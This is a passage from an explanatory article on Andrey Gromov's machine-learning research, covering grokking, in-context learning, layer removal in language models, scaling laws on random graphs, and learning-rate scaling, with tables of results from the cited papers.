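|---|---|---|
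| (4n + m²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4n + m²)³ + nm | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2n + 3m)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2n + 3m)⁴ − n² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5n³ + 2m⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5n³ + 2m⁴)² − m | 72.32% | 2.64% |

The 72 per cent figure fits the rule but suggests that the boundary is less sharp than the other cases imply. The researchers had no proof of the rule. They also built a larger network by hand, with separate parts for multiplication and addition, and it answered every question correctly for six polynomials that networks had failed to learn through ordinary training. Neural networks can therefore represent these functions, even though those with the usual designs and training methods do not learn them.

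### Learning a task from examples

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with functions of the form ax + by modulo 29. Each choice of a and b is a separate task, giving 29², or 841, tasks. A small transformer saw up to 32 worked examples of one task but never a or b, so it had to work out the next answer from the examples.

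With few training tasks, the transformer learned only those tasks. When a six-block model was trained on 256 or more tasks, it could also solve tasks outside its training set, and its accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time. The researchers interpreted this as a switch from recognising familiar tasks to working out new ones. With exactly 256 tasks, the new ability appeared during training and then faded, so they had to stop training early to keep it.

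Gromov and his colleagues also identified two methods that the models used. Suppose a = b = 6 and the prompt shows that x = 1, y = 2 gives 18. The answer for x = 3, y = 6 must be three times 18, or 54, which is 25 modulo 29. This method works only if the new question is a multiple of an earlier example. The second method adds multiples of several examples together, so it covers many more questions. A four-block model moved from the first method to the second as the number of examples grew to about ten, while a two-block model stayed with the first. The researchers could not explain every component of the deeper models.

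### Regularisation and interpretability

In Nanda's account of grokking, as Quanta Magazine describes it, two algorithms compete inside the network. The memorising algorithm forms first, but it must store every example, so regularisation gradually favours the general one. Test accuracy jumps once the network has discarded the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still presents this sequence. It adds that the competition account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise.

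Gromov's network shows that grokking does not require regularisation. Competition may still explain what happens in regularised networks, and his own runs confirm that regularisation speeds grokking up. In a later paper, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues attribute the delay to an early stage in which the network behaves as if its features were fixed. They proved that networks of Gromov's type can later generalise from far fewer examples, but their proof that gradient descent finds such solutions assumes a little regularisation, so their theory leaves the unregularised case partly open.

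Gromov (2023) said in a conference talk, *A simple model for Grokking modular arithmetic*, that the formula established "complete interpretability" of the learned algorithm. This claim is reasonable for his own two-layer network, apart from the remaining noise in its weights, but it does not hold for every network that learns the same task. When Ziming Liu and colleagues at MIT trained many networks on modular arithmetic, they could identify the algorithm in only about 40 per cent of cases, as Quanta Magazine reports. The formula also did not explain how training arrives at the cosines, which Doshi and colleagues listed as an open question.

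Later research has filled in some of that gap. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks throughout training and finds that their phases align, so that the units together produce the right answer by a kind of majority vote. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the existence of cosine weights that work does not explain why training would find them, and looks for the reason in the statistics of the training data.

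*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) both supports and limits Gromov's solution. In networks with ReLU units, a standard type that replaces negative numbers with zero, the weights formed square waves instead of cosines, but the phases still obeyed φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. This relation largely held even when wrong training answers had kept the network from generalising. The researchers extracted the phases from networks with 0.40 per cent accuracy and used them to build idealised versions that scored 95.8 per cent. They concluded that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present, which fits the early rise in Gromov's IPR.

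The long delay also depends on the training method. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, found that ordinary gradient descent changes the weights much faster in some directions than in others. When they equalized these speeds, networks learned modular addition after only a few passes through the data.

### From toy models to large networks

In the abstract of his 2024 talk to the American Physical Society, Gromov described two ways networks improve with more data and computing power. One is smooth and follows predictable power laws, which he later studied in scaling experiments with random graphs. The other is a sudden improvement on particular tasks, which he called "both unpredictable and uncontrollable". He included grokking and the "emergent capabilities" of large models in this second kind, and presented his simple models as a way to understand it.

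In Gromov's 2023 experiments, the jump came with longer training on fixed data, whereas emergent capabilities appear as the data or computing power grows. The in-context study is closer to emergence, since its jump came with more training tasks. The IPR gives some warning of a jump, but Gromov could design it only because he already had a formula for the solution, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does.

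Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, raised a broader objection in Quanta Magazine. He called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks that networks perform, and doubted that decoding one solution would reveal the general principles behind generalisation. In their papers with Gromov, Doshi and He acknowledge that their results come only from artificial tasks. Gromov's closest answer predates the objection. In his 2023 paper, he suggested that networks might also grok features of real-world data one at a time, in jumps so small that the overall curve looks smooth. He called for realistic models of data to test this possibility.

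Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob cite later reports of grokking in image and language tasks, so the effect is not limited to arithmetic. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking in systems that are not neural networks. Belkin's doubt about general principles is harder to answer, because the cosine solution depends on numbers that wrap around, and most data don't.

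## Experiments on language models at Meta

Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded its research lab FAIR in 2013 with Yann LeCun as its head. In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg combined FAIR with Meta's model-building and product teams in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Gromov's public record at Meta consists of research papers, several of them written with interns and university researchers. He and Kushal Tirumala, also of FAIR, are co-first authors of *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024). The paper lists Gromov at both FAIR and Maryland. Their co-authors were Hassan Shapourian of Cisco, Paolo Glorioso of Zyphra and Daniel Roberts of MIT and Sequoia Capital. Alberto Alfarano, who wrote the scaling-law paper with Gromov and Barkeshli, did the work at Meta but had moved to Axiom Math by the time the paper appeared.

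Gromov probably supervised Boris Shigida's internship at Meta, since he was the only other Meta author on the 2026 learning-rate paper. Dayal Singh Kalra, the intern on the curvature paper, had six Meta co-authors, and the paper does not name his supervisor. None of these papers mentions Gromov's rank or any duties on Meta's products.

### Removing layers

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to it. If the update is small, the next layer should work almost as well without it. Removing an early layer disturbs every layer after it, so Gromov and colleagues expected the deeper layers, those nearer the output, to be safer to remove.

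To compare two vectors x and y, they used the angle between them, divided by π:

d = (1/π) arccos(x·y / |x||y|)

This distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, ½ if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers measured it at the last token of each text, the only token whose vector depends on the whole text. To remove n layers, they compared the vector entering each layer with the vector entering the layer n places later, and deleted the block of n layers with the smallest distance. For example, if the smallest distance for n = 20 were between the inputs to layers 50 and 70, they would delete layers 50 to 69 and feed the input of layer 50 straight into layer 70.

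Layer 70 now receives a vector slightly different from those it received in training. The researchers repaired this mismatch, a step they called healing, by training the shortened model on a further 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They used QLoRA, which stores the weights at low precision and trains a small number of added ones, so each experiment could run on a single graphics processor.

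They tested seven openly available models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, stayed nearly level and then dropped suddenly to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The drop came when about 45 to 55 per cent of the layers had been removed from the Llama-2 models, 35 per cent from Mistral-7B, 25 per cent from Phi-2 and 20 per cent from the Qwen models.

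After healing, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where the MMLU score collapsed. A sudden change in a test score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model itself changed abruptly. The same caution applies to the "emergent capabilities" that Gromov discussed in his 2024 talk.

Deleting the deepest layers except the last one, without measuring any distances, worked badly before healing but almost as well as the distance-based method after it. The researchers took this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model new knowledge.

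Reasoning was more sensitive to the removal of layers. In Llama-2-70B, removing any layers lowered the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. This could mean that the deeper layers carry out reasoning, or that a model needs them whenever it must write many tokens before its answer. To test the second explanation, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions, and its score again held up until many layers had been removed. They saw this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter for reasoning and the shallower ones for stored knowledge. The test was weak, however, because even the intact model scored only about 43 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69 per cent when it did not.

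### Do models waste their deeper layers?

Newer models show similar signs of underuse. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B and found that layers in the second half changed the vector much less than those in the first. Skipping a later layer had little effect on what the layers after it computed, and almost none on later tokens. But it harmed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, so the second half seems to refine predictions rather than sit idle. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports underuse in Qwen-2.5 models across sizes, training methods and tasks, though it describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

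Researchers disagree about whether models use more layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues did not see this. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which covers five model families, reports some adjustment to difficulty, most clearly in models trained with fewer constraints. Those models reached plausible predictions in earlier layers when the task was easier.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel, as in an average of repeated measurements. In one small model, the middle layers turned the vectors of 99.6 per cent of tokens by similar small angles, and in deeper models of the same family each turn was smaller. Using about 200 training results from another family, the researchers estimated that the part of the loss due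 to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Extra layers would therefore help, but inefficiently, since doubling the number of layers would only halve that part of the loss.

Language models may underuse their deep layers partly because of how most of them normalise their vectors. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links this underuse to vectors that grow from layer to layer, which pushes deep layers towards passing on their input almost unchanged. Designs and training conditions that leave many weights or connections inactive were associated with less growth and better use of depth.

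But layers can produce similar vectors without being redundant. Suppose every layer added an update of the same length, at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that no two layers did the same thing. The second update would turn the vector by 45 degrees, a distance of 0.25. The fifty-first would turn it by only 8 degrees, or 0.045, because the sum of the fifty earlier updates is much longer than the new one.

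Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, derived a general version of this effect. Their measure of how many distinct states the vectors pass through stays below 2 for any number of layers, even when the updates are as varied as possible. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested scored 20 to 44 per cent lower still, largely because the layers' updates resembled each other, but Gahtan and colleagues warned against reading this as evidence that depth goes unused. This objection applies less to Gromov and colleagues' argument, because they used similarity to choose which layers to remove and then tested the models without them.

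*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of removing layers also depends on how MMLU is scored. Only the earliest layers mattered much when scoring compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed answers, but removing middle and deeper layers caused large drops as well when the model had to write its answer. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that written reasoning on MMLU survived the removal of layers, although the two groups used different models.

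Removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B could lower its accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 percentage points, and one of the critical layers was at the very end of the network. Removing a middle or later layer from Llama-3.1-8B made almost no difference on HellaSwag. The GSM8K result is therefore the better evidence for a link between deep layers and reasoning.

Retraining repairs only part of this damage. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers in their main comparison and retrained the shortened models on answers the intact models had written. A shortened Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90 per cent of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only about 63 per cent on tests that required written answers. A large gap remained even when the researchers retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own training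 problems.

| Model family | GSM8K score, intact | GSM8K score, shortened and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Shrestha and colleagues also asked for only the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy even though the model didn't have to write a long answer. This supports the 2024 suggestion that removing layers damages computation itself, but it places some of the critical layers in the middle of the network rather than among the deepest.

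In 2025, Gromov, Aditya Cowsik and Tianyu He trained distributed architectures, in which each token can take its own route through a network's modules. Gromov was also third of the 17 listed authors on *MobileLLM-Flash* (Huang, Fedorov and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar measure to rank layers for removal when designing language models for phones.

### Scaling laws on random graphs

If the amount of training data is fixed, the test loss of a model with N weights closely follows

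L(N) = E + A/N^α

where E is the error that no model can avoid, A is a constant and α determines how fast the rest of the error falls. This is a power law, and a similar one with exponent β describes the effect of more data.

A popular explanation is that these curves come from power laws already in the data. In English, for example, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. Theorists have shown that such patterns produce scaling laws in some simple models.

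Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the patterns are necessary. They built a graph of 8,192 points (nodes) joined at random by 53,292 links (edges), an average of about 13 neighbours per node. A random walk on the graph moves repeatedly from a node to one of its neighbours, each with equal probability. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in such walks, much as a language model predicts the next token. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law.

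The loss followed power laws anyway. The exponents averaged 1.028 for model size and 0.749 for data, so doubling model size removed about half of the avoidable error, and doubling the data removed about 40 per cent. Exponential curves fitted worse, with squared errors nearly 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data. The data exponent is also below 1, the value one would get by simply counting how often each step occurs.

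These results show that scaling laws do not require power laws in the data, though the power laws in language could still affect how language models scale. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that power laws might develop inside the network during training, even when the data have none.

The researchers then moved towards natural language in stages, using sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, then text generated by small transformers, and finally real web text. The table gives the mean exponents for two-layer transformers trained with the same settings.

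| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.028 | 0.749 |
| Each token depends on the last | 0.977 | 0.547 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.550 | 0.467 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.497 | 0.463 |
| Real web text | 0.501 | 0.408 |

The exponent for model size falls as the data become more like language, but is nearly the same in the last two rows. With more conventional training settings and longer passages, real text gave an exponent of 0.354. Changing the training settings therefore moved the exponent more than replacing generated text with real text did. The results on random graphs also depended on a careful search for good settings. The exponents for natural language remain unexplained.

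With the two-layer models, Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced a well-known disagreement about how to allocate computing power. In an early study, OpenAI researchers favoured enlarging the model faster than the data, while in the later Chinchilla study, DeepMind researchers favoured enlarging both at about the same rate. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to one result or the other, depending on whether they counted the weights that convert tokens into vectors.

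Gromov had earlier worked on a 2024 study of model collapse with Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and others. They found that models deteriorate when each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, but not when that output accumulates alongside the original data.

### Measuring curvature with a few trial steps

Barkeshli and colleagues suggested looking for the origin of scaling laws in how the loss landscape changes as models grow. Each possible setting of the weights is a location in this landscape, and the loss is its height. Training moves downhill in steps, and the learning rate η sets their size.

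In a valley with curvature λ, a step with η = 1/λ lands at the bottom. At η = 2/λ it lands equally high on the opposite side, and a larger η raises the loss. If λ is 10, the loss rises once η exceeds 0.2.

Researchers usually measure the curvature in the steepest direction. This measurement can take hundreds of rounds of calculation and needs second derivatives, which much of the fast software for training large models cannot compute. Most studies have therefore used networks with only about 10 million weights.

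Kalra and colleagues measure critical sharpness by trying steps of different sizes in the direction training is about to move the weights. They double or halve the step size until they have bracketed η_c, the value at which the loss begins to rise, and then narrow the range. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c. The search usually needs only five or six forward passes, which run data through the model to calculate the loss.

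Critical sharpness measures curvature only in the direction of the training update, so it can miss greater curvature in other directions. In small image-recognition networks trained on all their data at once, it stayed nearly constant early in training while the maximum curvature was already rising. In a language model trained with more typical methods, the two measures followed similar trends.

In small networks trained with a constant learning rate η, curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Kalra and colleagues used saved versions of the open OLMo-2 models to show that the rise also occurs in a language model with 7 billion weights.

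They also adapted the measure to fine-tuning by checking how far a model can move towards a new task before its loss on the original training data rises. Mixing in more of the original data let the model move further. Scores were better on GSM8K when fine-tuning went beyond this limit and on MMLU when it stayed within it, so developers can use the measure to decide how much original data to include.

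### Learning rates for larger models

Developers want to find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one, because repeating the search at full size is very expensive. Shigida and colleagues found that this fails for nGPT, a transformer that keeps many of its vectors at length 1 and trains unusually fast. Its best learning rate changed with the model's width (the number of entries in each of its vectors) and with the amount of training. Shigida, Boris Hanin of Princeton and Gromov therefore devised a new set of rules, which they called νGPT.

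Suppose the large model is 16 times as wide as the small one and trains for 8 times as many steps. The rule for training length multiplies every learning rate by 8^(−1/3), or ½. For the weights inside the layers and at the output, the rules for width then multiply the rate by 16^(−3/4), or ⅛, so the final rate is 1/16 of the original. For the weights that convert tokens into vectors, they multiply it by 16^(−1/2), or ¼, so the final rate is ⅛ of the original.

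An established method called μP uses an exponent of −1 for the weights inside the layers, assuming that weights and vectors become fully aligned during training. Shigida and colleagues measured only partial alignment in nGPT, which led them to −3/4. The exponent of −1/3 for training length comes from experiments and matches earlier measurements on ordinary transformers.

With these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same across widths, depths and training lengths, and the models performed as well as carefully tuned nGPT models or slightly better. The main benefit is that searching for the learning rate takes less compute.

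The depth rule, which the researchers adapted from earlier work, makes each layer's initial contribution inversely proportional to the number of layers. Layers in a deeper νGPT model therefore initially make smaller changes, like the shrinking updates that Liu and colleagues measured in trained models. Shigida and colleagues acknowledge that such scaling may reduce the diversity of what the layers learn.
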